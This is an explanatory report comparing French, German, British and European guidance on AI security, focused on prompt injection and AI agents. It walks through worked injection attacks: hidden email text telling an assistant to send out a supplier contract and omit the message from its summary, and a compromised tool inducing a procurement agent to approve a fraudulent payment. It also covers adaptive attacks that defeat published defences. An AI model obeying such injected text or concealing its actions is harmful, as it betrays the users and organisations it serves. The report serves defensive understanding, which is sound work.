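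These recommendations are less helpful with the chatbot's false message about a refund. An employee who approves payments might not see what the chatbot tells customers, and ANSSI recommends quality tests but does not explain what to measure. For public services, ANSSI also advises checking responses before users receive them. This could stop the false message, but only if the responses were checked against the payment system.

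Another approach is to plan for incidents whatever their cause. The American guide of October 2026 on AI agents that act without instructions has five stages, from preparation to reporting. *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* (Belfiore, 2026) describes them for French readers. The guide applies only to agents in training or evaluation, so it would not help the warehouse or the shop.

### ANSSI's publications in 2026

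ANSSI also says in its February threat review that it has seen models with built-in limitations or censorship, but that the subject is outside its remit. A ministry choosing a model would want to know which models these are and what they leave out. The review does not name them in its text or give advice on the problem.

Vincent Strubel, ANSSI's director general, told the National Assembly's defence committee on 13 May that AI does not yet come with the same security guarantees as ordinary software (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 67*, 2026). If many organisations quickly adopt the same models, the resulting "monoculture" could create weaknesses throughout the digital economy. The Paris paper is of limited use against this danger because it mostly helps each organisation assess its own system.

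The division of labour may also change. At the same hearing, the committee's acting chair said the prime minister had announced a national authority for digital technology and AI, which would impose security rules on all ministries.

In May, ANSSI also took part in the G7 bill of materials and, on 27 May, a declaration of the G7 cybersecurity working group. On 4 December, it assessed whether recent mathematical advances made with AI threaten encryption. It concluded that they have no immediate practical effect, since the new attack Anthropic published would need more than 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations. It still urged organisations to move their sensitive systems by the end of 2030 to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

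Two new ANSSI guides extend the 2024 recommendations. *Sécuriser un système IA agentique*, published on 30 October, is a short guide to securing AI agents, mainly for security professionals. *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*, published on 17 November, covers systems that look up outside information before they answer, like the one with the vector database. ANSSI warns that attackers have already exploited some of the published weaknesses in such systems. Besides protecting sources, the guide covers how organisations select them, a topic close to data quality, which ANSSI left out in 2024.

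## Germany's BSI and the problem of prompt injection

Germany's BSI has published on fairness and transparency, and also on data quality and model performance, which ANSSI leaves to others. But BSI faces the same difficulty with prompt injection as every other agency, because nobody knows how to make a language model reliably ignore instructions in text it is only meant to read.

### BSI's wider remit

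BSI divides its AI research into the same three parts as ANSSI, all of which involve an attacker. But BSI's *Artificial Intelligence* also describes a centre of excellence, set up in 2019, that covers reliability, explainability, fairness, non-discrimination and data quality. BSI's reason for this range is that standards for ordinary IT don't transfer directly to AI, so auditors need new criteria and test methods to certify an AI system.

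The centre's first result was BSI's *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021), a set of such criteria. It sets a baseline that independent auditors can check, and applies to services that use standard machine-learning methods and improve with training data. AIC4 adds to C5, BSI's general catalogue of minimum requirements for cloud services. According to BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, the additional criteria cover security, performance, reliability, data quality, explainability and bias.

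BSI has since published Quaidal, a catalogue that turns the EU AI Act's requirements for training data, such as relevance and completeness, into concrete steps, as heise online's *Data quality* describes. It has also published test catalogues for AI in public administration and finance, as usd's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* reports. The finance catalogue has almost 100 criteria in ten areas, and d-fine's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* lists fairness and transparency among the subjects.

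Consumer protection is another reason for the breadth, because a biased or unreliable product can harm consumers whether or not an attacker is involved. In late 2025, BSI's Saarbrücken office had about 30 staff and two AI units, according to *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben* (Kühn, 2025), a talk by one of the agency's AI specialists. One unit works on the security of AI. The other develops assessment methods and gives technical support to digital consumer protection, which includes helping consumers judge AI products for themselves.

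BSI's remit is therefore broader than ANSSI's, and broader than what the Five Eyes agencies had covered in their joint guidance up to 2025. The 2023 guidelines, which BSI co-signed, left tests for safety and fairness out of scope. Part of the difference only reflects how countries divide the work. France assigns personal data issues to CNIL and performance testing to LNE, while BSI does some comparable work itself.

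The breadth of BSI's work matters for the warehouse whose cameras ignored people in green jackets, because a catalogue on data quality would apply even if no attacker had poisoned the training data. BSI has also worked with Germany's technical inspection association on AI in transport, where a car has to recognise traffic signs and can fail without any attack if a sign is dirty, damaged or half hidden by bad weather.

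BSI's criteria also come closer than ANSSI's to covering the chatbot's false refund message, since an auditor checking performance and reliability could compare what the chatbot promises with what the payment system does. The auditor would probably have to devise that test without guidance from AIC4, which dates from February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT was released.

BSI's broad remit seems to require tools for explaining a model's answers after the fact, but it warned in a 2025 white paper on explainable AI that problems with these methods make their use in audits and consumer protection questionable. An auditor may get a plausible explanation for a rejected loan and still not know why the model rejected it.

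### Why a language model cannot separate instructions from data

BSI first published its general report on generative AI in May 2023. Alt, Ibisch and colleagues (2024) restructured it, putting the countermeasures into one chapter because several of them work against more than one risk. In July 2023 the agency also warned about text, such as a web page or an email, that reaches a model through an application. BSI's *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023) calls this an "intrinsic vulnerability" of language models built into applications.

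Suppose an employee in a purchasing department has an AI assistant that can read the inbox, search the company's files and send emails. The employee asks it to summarise the weekend's messages. One of them, from a stranger, looks like a routine enquiry. But the stranger has added white text on a white background below the signature, instructing the assistant to find the latest supplier contract, send it to an outside address and leave this message out of the summary.

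The assistant then works through four steps:

1. The software assembles one long prompt from the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the text of all the emails.
2. It converts the prompt into a sequence of tokens. The colour of the letters is lost, so the hidden sentence looks like any other.
3. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats the calculation.
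4. If the result contains a command to search files or send an email, the software around the model carries it out with the employee's access rights.

The attack happens in the third step. The model processes the employee's request and the stranger's sentence together, and both affect the result. Developers can put markers around the emails and train the model to give more weight to the text outside them. This makes the attack much less likely to succeed. But the model learned how to treat the markers from examples, and a stranger who finds the right wording can still override them.

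Prompt injection attacks have worked on widely used products. The Decoder's *Germany's cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats* mentions two cases: Google's Gemini leaked data after processing a manipulated calendar entry, and hidden instructions in an email's HTML compromised ChatGPT's Deep Research tool.

### The NCSC's argument from SQL injection

Britain's NCSC published the most careful official argument about this weakness in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, is addressed to security professionals who mistake prompt injection for a familiar problem.

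The familiar problem, SQL injection, affects databases, most of which take commands in a language called SQL. A website might build a command by joining "find the customer named" to whatever a visitor types into a form. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can then make the database reveal or change its contents. Programmers fixed this with *parameterised queries*, which send the command with a gap for the name and send the visitor's text separately, so the database treats whatever the visitor types as a name.

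David C argues that language models have no underlying distinction between data and instructions and only predict the next token, so prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way that SQL injection was. Filters, special training and markers all try to impose that distinction on a technology that lacks it.

The proposed alternative is to think of the model as a *confused deputy*, an older term for a program with high privileges that somebody with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. The email assistant fits this description because it has the right to open the contract and the stranger does not. Programmers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable", so designers can reduce the likelihood and damage of an attack but should expect some risk to remain. If a company cannot tolerate that risk, a language model may be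 the wrong tool.

This argument is based on how current models work, and David C words it as a strong possibility. A future model might keep instructions and information apart. One could also object that people have the same weakness, since fraudsters regularly talk employees into paying false invoices. Companies accept that employees can be fooled and limit what one employee can pay without a second signature, which is roughly what David C recommends for models.

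Programmers have known about SQL injection since the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after databases had become part of many websites whose owners had done little about the risk. Safer defaults became common only after a decade of breaches. David C fears a similar wave of attacks as companies build generative AI into most of their applications.

### BSI's guide to evasion attacks

In November 2025, a month before the NCSC's article, BSI published *Evasion Attacks on LLMs – Countermeasures in Practice*. BSI uses "evasion" for any attack on a running model that gets around its safeguards, including prompt injections and *jailbreaks*, in which users themselves prompt a model to ignore its restrictions. ANSSI's Paris paper had used the word more narrowly, for altered inputs that a system misjudges.

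The guide is for developers and IT managers who run a ready-made model, such as one of OpenAI's. According to BSI's announcement, quoted in Paganini's *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs* (2025), the measures can make attacks harder or reduce the damage. They include filters, carefully structured prompts, sandboxing, staff training and asking the user to confirm an action before the system takes it. BSI added a checklist and worked use cases. The material comes from public sources, and according to the abstract reproduced in Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), the guide's main value is its systematic approach.

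Hussain's *BSI: Guide to Avoiding Evasion Attacks on LLMs*, a summary on an IT company's blog, gives three measures from the baseline that BSI suggests as a starting point. Each would do something different for the purchasing department:

- *Structured prompts* keep the developer's instructions and the emails in separate, labelled sections. The model is then less likely to follow the stranger's sentence.
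- *Labels and reasoning* show where data came from and why the system took an action. The employee might see that the idea of sending the contract came from a stranger's email.
- *Minimising action privileges* limits the actions that the model can trigger to those the task requires. An assistant that only writes summaries would have no command for sending emails.

Only the last of these measures still works when the model has followed an injected instruction and nobody is monitoring it, because structured prompts depend on how the model responds and labels depend on an employee paying attention.

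BSI also recommends filtering inputs and outputs, whereas the NCSC's David C warns against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Hussain's examples of attacks include text in Base64, an encoding that looks like random letters but that many models can read. The two agencies don't contradict each other, since BSI treats filters as one layer among several and states that there is "no single bullet proof solution". But a manager with a small budget would get different ideas from the two documents about what to buy first.

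### The six zero trust principles

BSI and ANSSI had published *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* three months earlier, in August 2025. Zero trust starts from the assumption that an attacker has already got in, as NKCS's *BSI Zero Trust position paper published* explains. This suits prompt injection well, because a designer who assumes that the attacker already controls the model relies much less on preventing the injection.

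The paper, subtitled *Foundation for Secure Agentic Systems*, is written for system architects, operators and public authorities. *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, an entry in Universidad de los Andes' database of AI policies, lists the six principles and notes that they are not mandatory and prescribe no specific technology. A company therefore has to work out what each one means for its own system. The purchasing department might apply them as follows.

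*Authentication and authorisation* would give the assistant its own identity, with rights that depend on the task. While it summarises emails, it can read only the inbox, so the search for the contract fails. The protection is weaker when a task needs more rights. To answer an enquiry using the price list, the assistant needs access to the list and permission to send an email, and the person who wrote the enquiry can try to misuse both. Checking the employee's password doesn't help, because the employee's login is genuine.

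*Input and output restrictions* limit what goes into the model and what comes out. The software could delete invisible text before the model receives it, which would stop this stranger's attack. It could also refuse to send attachments to addresses outside an approved list. An attacker could get past the first check by putting the instruction in visible text in the middle of a long message. The second check fails if the attacker has taken over an approved supplier's mailbox.

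*Sandboxing* would confine the attachments that the assistant opens and any code that it runs, so a malicious spreadsheet could damage only the sandbox. But an email assistant has to be able to send emails, so sandboxing would not stop it from emailing out the contract. Designers could prevent this by blocking outgoing email, but the assistant could then no longer send anything.

*Monitoring, reporting and controlling* would give the security team a record of the assistant's actions. A search for contracts straight after an email from an unknown sender is suspicious, and software could stop the assistant at that point. Without an automatic stop, the team would find out only after the contract had been stolen. David C adds that attackers usually need several tries, so failed commands may be an early sign of an attack. The company's logs would show these failures only if the attacker experimented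 on the company's own assistant rather than on a separately bought copy of the product.

*Threat intelligence* means learning from attacks on others. If another company reports enquiries with white text under the signature, the purchasing department's security team can search its own mail for similar ones. This doesn't protect the first victims, and a small change in wording or layout may make the report out of date.

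*Awareness* covers the people who build and use the system. Developers need to understand prompt injection, but David C warns that even experienced web developers don't understand it well. The employee should know that a summary can be wrong or incomplete. This knowledge is little help in practice, though, because the summary leaves out the message that would arouse suspicion.

The six principles work least well against the attack's omission of a message. They can keep the contract inside the company, but the stranger may still control some of what the employee reads. No privilege can be removed to prevent this, because summarizing is the assistant's purpose. Ordinary software could print a list of senders and subject lines beneath each summary, which would at least show that a message was missing.

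Both agencies want people to stay in charge of important decisions. ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026), the French agency's short notice about the paper, mentions human supervision of critical decisions and limits on access rights. Kühn is blunter in the slides, calling blind trust in a model's output dangerous and advising against fully autonomous operation without human oversight.

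### How well filters and trained resistance hold up

Some early results suggested that model-level defences worked nearly all the time, which would make the agencies' pessimism about them unjustified. David C cites Microsoft's work on *spotlighting*, a technique that marks data so that a model can recognise it. In Microsoft's 2024 experiments, spotlighting cut the success rate of attacks from over 50 per cent to below 2 per cent.

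Tests like this tend to use a fixed collection of attacks, written without the defence in mind. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, which David C also links to, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each of twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, keeping what worked and changing what didn't. The defences included spotlighting, several filters and several specially trained models. For most of them, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve.

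These attackers could make many attempts and see how the system responded, whereas a stranger who hides white text in an email usually hears nothing back. The result is best read as what a determined attacker can achieve with enough practice. That figure is relevant to a company with a valuable contract to protect, but a filter may stop nearly all of the crude, mass-produced attacks that an ordinary user mostly receives.

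Developers have also made the models more resistant. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with a single attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance, a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, so some targets evidently resisted all hundred attempts. This is real progress, but it is still far weaker protection than a parameterised query, against which the hundredth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first.

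A low success rate is also less reassuring when an attack is easy to repeat. If a defence lets through one malicious email in a thousand, an attacker who sends one email to each of 5,000 companies using the same assistant can expect to succeed at about five of them. Security engineers don't usually accept that failure rate, but they might if a successful attack could do little harm.

### Limiting the damage by design

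All three documents lead to the conclusion that designers should limit what a deceived model can do. David C prefers *deterministic* safeguards, meaning ordinary program code that always gives the same output for the same input and that a prompt cannot override. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, trace such limits to design principles that have guided security engineers for about fifty years, such as least privilege and *complete mediation*, the rule that a system checks every access.

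David C repeats a simple version of this rule from a conversation between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model that reads someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an assistant that can search a company's files loses that right as soon as it opens an email from a stranger, because the stranger has no right to search them.

A more elaborate design separates planning from reading. Hussain lists two patterns of this kind from BSI's guide, one that uses two models and one that fixes a plan before carrying it out. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), whose work at Google and ETH Zurich David C calls one of the first major publications on this approach, combined similar ideas in a system named CaMeL. In the purchasing department, it would work roughly like this:

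1. The first model receives only the employee's request and writes a short program: fetch the weekend's emails, summarise each one, show the result.
2. The second model reads the emails and writes the summaries. It has no tools, so it cannot search or send anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. It blocks any step that breaks a rule, such as sending a company file to an address found in an email.

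The stranger's instruction reaches only the second model, which cannot carry it out. This protection doesn't depend on how persuasive the wording is, so an attacker gains little by testing different wordings in advance. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for AI agents, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with its security guarantees in place, while an undefended system completed 84 per cent.

That evidence supports the agencies' conclusion about actions, but it provides little assurance about the text, because the second model can still follow an instruction in the stranger's email to write a false summary. The guarantee also depends on how well the company writes its rules. If a rule lets the assistant send files to any supplier, a compromised supplier can receive them.

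A loss of seven percentage points is fairly small, but it is an average over test tasks, and strict separation makes some useful tasks nearly impossible. One is "Do what the customer asks in this email", where the employee wants the assistant to follow instructions in someone else's text. The rule about dropping privileges has the same effect. An assistant that loses access to the price list whenever it opens an outside email cannot answer enquiries about prices, even though a purchasing department might have bought it for that work.

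Asking a person to approve each action restores some of the assistant's usefulness, but it takes time. If the assistant drafts 80 replies a day and the employee spends 15 seconds checking each one, the checks take 20 minutes. The larger problem is that hardly anyone checks the eightieth reply as carefully as the first. Zhang and colleagues include *psychological acceptability* among the old principles, and it applies here because people find ways around security that gets in their way, or click "approve" without reading. It probably makes sense to require approval only for the few actions that would do serious harm, and let software block or allow the rest.

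Coding assistants show how much pressure there is to give up these limits. In joint recommendations for managers and developers, BSI and ANSSI advise that the tools are no substitute for experienced programmers and that companies should expand quality control as their developers produce more code. Some of the time the tools save therefore goes into checking. Newer assistants that read online documentation and run commands by themselves combine untrusted text with broad powers. The zero trust principles are meant to keep the two apart, but much of these assistants' value comes from having both.

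Companies that use the models bear most of this burden. They have to separate the components, write the rules and accept the lost convenience, even though the weakness is in a product that somebody else sells. In October 2026, BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, accused AI providers of a lax attitude to IT security and called the industry's voluntary commitments insufficient, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz*.

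## The British code of practice and the European standard made from it

Britain has also relied on voluntary commitments but has tried to make them more precise. The government turned the 2023 guidelines into a code of numbered requirements, which the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) then made into a standard.

### From guidelines to standard

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) led the development of the code. In May 2024 it published a draft based on the guidelines, in the UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, and received 123 responses. DSIT published the final version, *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), on 31 January 2025. According to its press release (DSIT, 2025), the department developed the code "in close collaboration with NCSC", and the two held workshops to check that it covered the risks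 respondents had raised.

DSIT commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the IT company Kainos, to write a companion guide, and officials from DSIT and the NCSC reviewed each draft. *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* gives examples of how different organisations could meet each provision. One is a small retailer whose chatbot helps customers choose products and track orders, much like the shop in the earlier examples.

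DSIT then took both documents to ETSI because industry has a large role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast, according to DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). ETSI's committee on securing AI published a technical specification, TS 104 223, less than three months after the code, under the title *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies from more than 30 European countries then reviewed it, and ETSI (2025) adopted it as a European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. These bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it nationally and withdraw any conflicting standards.

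The requirements hardly changed at ETSI. The European standard still explains one of its definitions by referring to what "the voluntary Code" expects. The clearest difference is that the specification listed 21 outside documents as necessary for applying it, including a beta version of an OpenAI safety framework, while the European standard makes them optional reading.

### Principles, grades and duties

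The code has 13 principles, containing 72 provisions by ETSI's count (2025). "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" something that is possible. DSIT expects anyone who follows the code to meet at least all the "shall" provisions.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions with a "shall" |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as function and performance; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | 18 of 26 |
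| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | 22 of 31 |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected | 4 of 5 |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 3 of 8 |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 of 2 |

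Every provision on the supply chain contains a requirement, but only one of the five provisions on human responsibility and one of the four on monitoring do. The code is therefore strictest on subjects that security teams already know from other software.

It assigns most duties to three roles:

- *Developers* create or adapt a model or system. They have to keep an audit trail, separate development from the live system and provide security updates where possible. If they let customers query a model, they also have to counter attacks through that interface. The code suggests limiting the rate of queries, which the NSA's 2024 guidance did not.
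- *System operators* put a model to use. They have to test the system before deployment, log what it does and tell users how it handles their data. An operator that chooses a poorly documented model has to justify the choice in writing and share the explanation with users.
- *Data custodians* control permissions for data and protect its integrity. They have to ensure that the use of a system suits the sensitivity of the data behind it.

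One organisation can have all three roles. The shop is a system operator because it runs a chatbot on its own servers. If it trains the model further on old customer conversations, it also becomes a developer, because DSIT widened that definition after the consultation to include anyone who adapts a model. It is also a data custodian because it controls those conversations. Nearly the whole code would then apply to the shop.

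Some of the requirements leave a lot of room for interpretation. Developers must give confidential model weights "proportionate protections", which is much less specific than the NSA's advice on vaults and two-person control. Sotiropoulos defines "regularly" as anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk. When developers cannot resolve a threat, as with prompt injection, they must tell operators, who must tell users. The 2023 guidelines had a similar exception.

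### How one requirement tightened

The table follows the 2023 guidelines' advice on cryptographic hashes into the standard.

| Text | What it asks for | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, November 2023 | Providers "compute and share cryptographic hashes and/or signatures" of model files and datasets as soon as they have trained the model | Advice |
| Draft code, May 2024 | Developers include hashes or signatures in their documentation | Should |
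| Code, January 2025 | Developers release hashes for model components that they make available to others | Shall |
| ETSI specification and European standard, April and December 2025 | The same as the code | Shall |

DSIT made hashing a requirement because respondents asked for it, but the requirement covers less than the 2023 advice from NCSC and its partners. That advice included datasets and mentioned digital signatures, while the code mentions only model components and leaves out signatures. The code also sets no deadline for hashing, so a developer could meet the requirement by hashing a file that an intruder had already altered.

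The provisions on training data are more useful. The code says that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all", and therefore requires them to document where public data came from. It recommends recording the address of each web page and when it was collected. A developer could use those records to look for individual poisoned documents, which a bill of materials does not allow.

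DSIT weakened one provision of the draft, which had required "effective safeguards around model outputs through non-AI components and processes". For the shop, this could have meant automatically checking the chatbot's refund messages against the payment system. Some respondents misread the principle containing this provision, and others found it too burdensome. DSIT replaced the requirement with a recommendation to build in human oversight.

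The final code does little about the false refund message. The shop has to tell customers about the chatbot's limitations, but a line of small print under the chat window might be enough. The code also recommends checking logs to see that a model still produces "desired outputs", which could reveal the problem if the shop counts truthful answers as desired.

DSIT deliberately limited the code to security. Half of those who answered a question on whether the code should contain more provisions said it should, and many of their suggestions concerned ethics, bias or safety. DSIT rejected these, saying that other parts of the department cover those subjects. The implementation guide is slightly broader. Its list of threats includes "excessive agency", where an AI system can act beyond its intended scope, which can cause harm even without an attacker.

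### What force the texts have

A "shall" in the voluntary code or the European standard binds only organisations that choose to follow it, but a standard is easier to write into a contract. In *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, Hall, a DSIT official, expects organisations to use EN 304 223 in procurement, supplier requirements and audits. If the shop's contract required a model developer to meet the standard, a developer that released no hashes would be in breach. The shop could have put the 2023 guidelines in a contract too, but their looser wording would have left more room for dispute.

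Audits are more difficult because an auditor would have to decide what "proportionate" means, even though Hall describes the standard's requirements as "clear, testable". The implementation guide leaves it to standards bodies and the certification industry to explain how to verify that an organisation has met each provision. ETSI's separate specification for such assessments, TS 104 216, was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Germany's BSI, by contrast, wrote its AIC4 criteria for auditors in 2021.

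### The AI Act's security duties

The EU's AI Act is a statute, and companies that break the duties described here can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

Article 15 applies to *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must ensure that these systems achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The systems must resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour, with measures where appropriate against poisoned data, tampered pre-trained components, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The shop's chatbot would probably not count as high-risk. For a lender's model, the article avoids ANSSI's difficulty with faults of unknown cause, because it covers inaccurate decisions as well as attacks.

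Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes when training a model took more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, which should include protecting the weights from theft. They must also test the model adversarially, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble counts unintended problems of control among those risks, so the article covers some model behaviour that the British code leaves out.

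The duties in Article 55 began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Article 15 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the supporting standards were late.

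Those supporting standards matter because a company is presumed to comply with the Act if it follows a *harmonised standard*, one written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal. EN 304 223 does not appear to be one. Its entry in Estonia's catalogue, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives or regulations. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) says the standard supports the Act's cybersecurity provisions, but notes that a committee of two other European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the standards that "will underpin" the Act. A lender that meets EN 304 223 would have useful evidence of good security but would still have to show that it complies with Article 15.

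Article 55, the binding text, is in some ways the least specific. It requires "adequate" protection, which could be interpreted in many ways, whereas under the voluntary standard developers should publish hashes and a policy for reporting vulnerabilities.

### Evidence of use

Estonia adopted the European standard on 31 December 2025 and Slovenia followed in January, but national bodies have to adopt European standards, so this is weak evidence that companies use them. Between 83 and 90 per cent of consultation respondents supported each principle of the draft British code, but they could support a principle without applying it.

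DSIT also studied the market for AI security and found a significant number of firms selling services that correspond to parts of the code. This suggests that companies can buy help, but it doesn't show whether many do. The draft code proposed monitoring how widely organisations took up its principles, which would be better evidence of adoption. ETSI's May 2026 article gives no figure for how many organisations meet the standard, and Hall describes the standard's role in procurement and audits as still to come.

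Any such number would be hard to interpret because there is no finished assessment method. Two companies could both say they follow the standard when one has hired independent testers and the other has only filled in a checklist.

### Voluntary baselines and binding rules

Speed is a good argument for the voluntary route. ETSI adopted the European standard less than 19 months after DSIT published its first draft. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and most of the Act's high-risk duties were to start more than five years later, even under the original timetable. The comparison is a little unfair because the Act covers far more than security, but attacks on AI change quickly enough that the difference matters.

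Voluntary texts are also easier to apply abroad than laws. Britain cannot legislate for American AI companies' work in America, but those companies can adopt an ETSI standard. ETSI has mapped its requirements to American and Singaporean guidance so that companies don't have to start again for each country.

The main argument for binding rules is that companies have weak incentives to comply without them. Of the organisations that answered DSIT's question about costs, 62 per cent expected the code to have financial or other impacts on them, though very few gave figures. DSIT replied that a successful attack costs more than good security. But a company has to pay for security, while it may never suffer a successful attack. Customers would also bear part of the loss. If the shop's chatbot leaked their addresses, the shop might lose some business, but the customers would receive the scam calls.

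Some respondents wanted DSIT to make the requirements mandatory immediately. DSIT declined, citing the 80 per cent who had supported its plan for a voluntary code and a global standard. This is not a strong reason, because many responses came from trade and membership bodies, whose members might have to pay for compliance.

Voluntary standards can become law. Britain published a code for internet-connected household devices in 2018, and ETSI made a European standard from it in 2020. In April 2024, three of the code's 13 guidelines became legal requirements, including a ban on shared default passwords. Parts of the AI code could also become law, but in January 2025 the government promised binding requirements only for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful AI systems. The code would remain voluntary for the shop and most of the other organisations it addresses.

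## AI agents and the arrival of model behaviour in the guidance

The British code and the European standard based on it say little about AI systems that cause harm when nobody has attacked them. The Five Eyes agencies began to address this problem in December 2025, in guidance for factories and power plants, and went much further in May 2026, in guidance on AI agents.

### Safety decisions in factories and power plants

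*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises operators of critical infrastructure on adding AI to the computers that run physical equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC led the work, and seven other agencies joined them, including Germany's BSI. The paper uses "safety" to mean physical safety, for example at a dam or a wastewater plant. This is narrower than what AI researchers mean by the word, but it includes harm from faults as well as from attacks.

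The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because these models are unreliable and can invent plausible answers. In intelligence assessments, "almost certainly" expresses a probability, so it's an odd choice for advice. An operator could read it as leaving room for exceptions.

The agencies consider simpler predictive models better suited to use near the machinery, where they might spot a failing pump. Language models are typically used in the business offices, on data exported from the plant. The plant should preferably send that data out without giving the AI system inbound access. The plant should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, because "humans are responsible for functional safety".

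A person overseeing an AI system is a weak safeguard if frequent false alarms wear them out. Suppose the system makes 1,000 checks a day, and one of them concerns a machine that is about to fail. If it wrongly flags 2 per cent of the healthy machines, the operator gets about 20 false alarms for each real one and may soon start ignoring the alarms. The agencies want operators to know this ratio. They also warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the skill to run the plant by hand.

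All of these are failures of competence. Under one recommendation that goes a little further, vendors should tell customers when they find signs that an AI product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Software makers already disclose flaws that an attacker could exploit, and this would extend the practice to bad behaviour.

### Five kinds of risk in AI agents

The Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026, with CISA, the NSA and the Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies as co-authors. It mainly covers agents built on language models. These agents combine a model with tools, outside data, memory and a way of planning, and they pursue goals that nobody has fully specified.

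NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) widens the scope of earlier guidance by covering "risks arising from agentic AI behaviour" as well as threats to agents. The 2023 guidelines had left safety testing to others. The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with a scenario.

| Category | Scenario | What starts the trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A procurement agent with broad access changes contracts and approves payments for an attacker | The attacker compromises a low-risk tool |
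| Design and configuration | A customer support agent relies on permissions from start-up, and an attacker gets from there to billing and refunds | The attacker compromises a scheduling component |
| Behaviour | An agent that installs security patches also deletes the firewall logs | A malicious insider asks it to |
| Structural | Several agents overload the system, accept each other's invented results and pick a harmful tool | A small flaw in how the agents hand over work |
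| Accountability | Several agents produce a wrong payment or record, and nobody can tell which one caused it | An error, with no attacker |

The design scenario depends on when the system checks permissions. If an agent checks at nine o'clock that a component may open customer accounts, and the company withdraws that permission at noon, the agent may still act on the old permission in the afternoon. Checking permission for each request would prevent this.

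In the structural scenario, the agents keep replanning until the system runs short of resources, one agent fills a gap with an invented result, and the next treats that result as fact. The failure comes from how the agents interact rather than from any single cause, so testing each agent alone could miss it.

The behaviour scenario is a strange choice because it mainly illustrates a privilege problem. An insider tells the agent to "clean up" the logs and the agent obeys. The main fault is that the agent had the right to delete them and took orders from somebody outside the privileged IT group. The accountability scenario, by contrast, does not require an attacker.

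### The procurement agent as a confused deputy

In the privilege scenario, an attacker gets a payment approved without stealing anyone's password. A company has given its procurement agent access to the finance system, email and contracts, and checked those permissions only once, when it installed the agent. Suppose the low-risk tool is a currency converter, which nobody worries about because it only returns exchange rates. The attack could then run like this:

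1. The attacker takes over the converter, which has no access to money or contracts.
2. The agent asks for an exchange rate. The converter returns the rate, along with text telling the agent to change a supplier's bank details and approve an invoice.
3. The agent follows the text, because a language model cannot reliably separate instructions from data.
4. The finance system checks whether the agent may approve invoices. It may, so the payment goes through.
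5. The log shows a payment by an authorised agent, and other agents that trust the procurement agent treat the invoice as settled.

The agent is a confused deputy, a term the NCSC's David C applied to language models in general. In the fourth step, the finance system correctly identifies the agent but does not detect that the agent is acting for someone with no right to the money.

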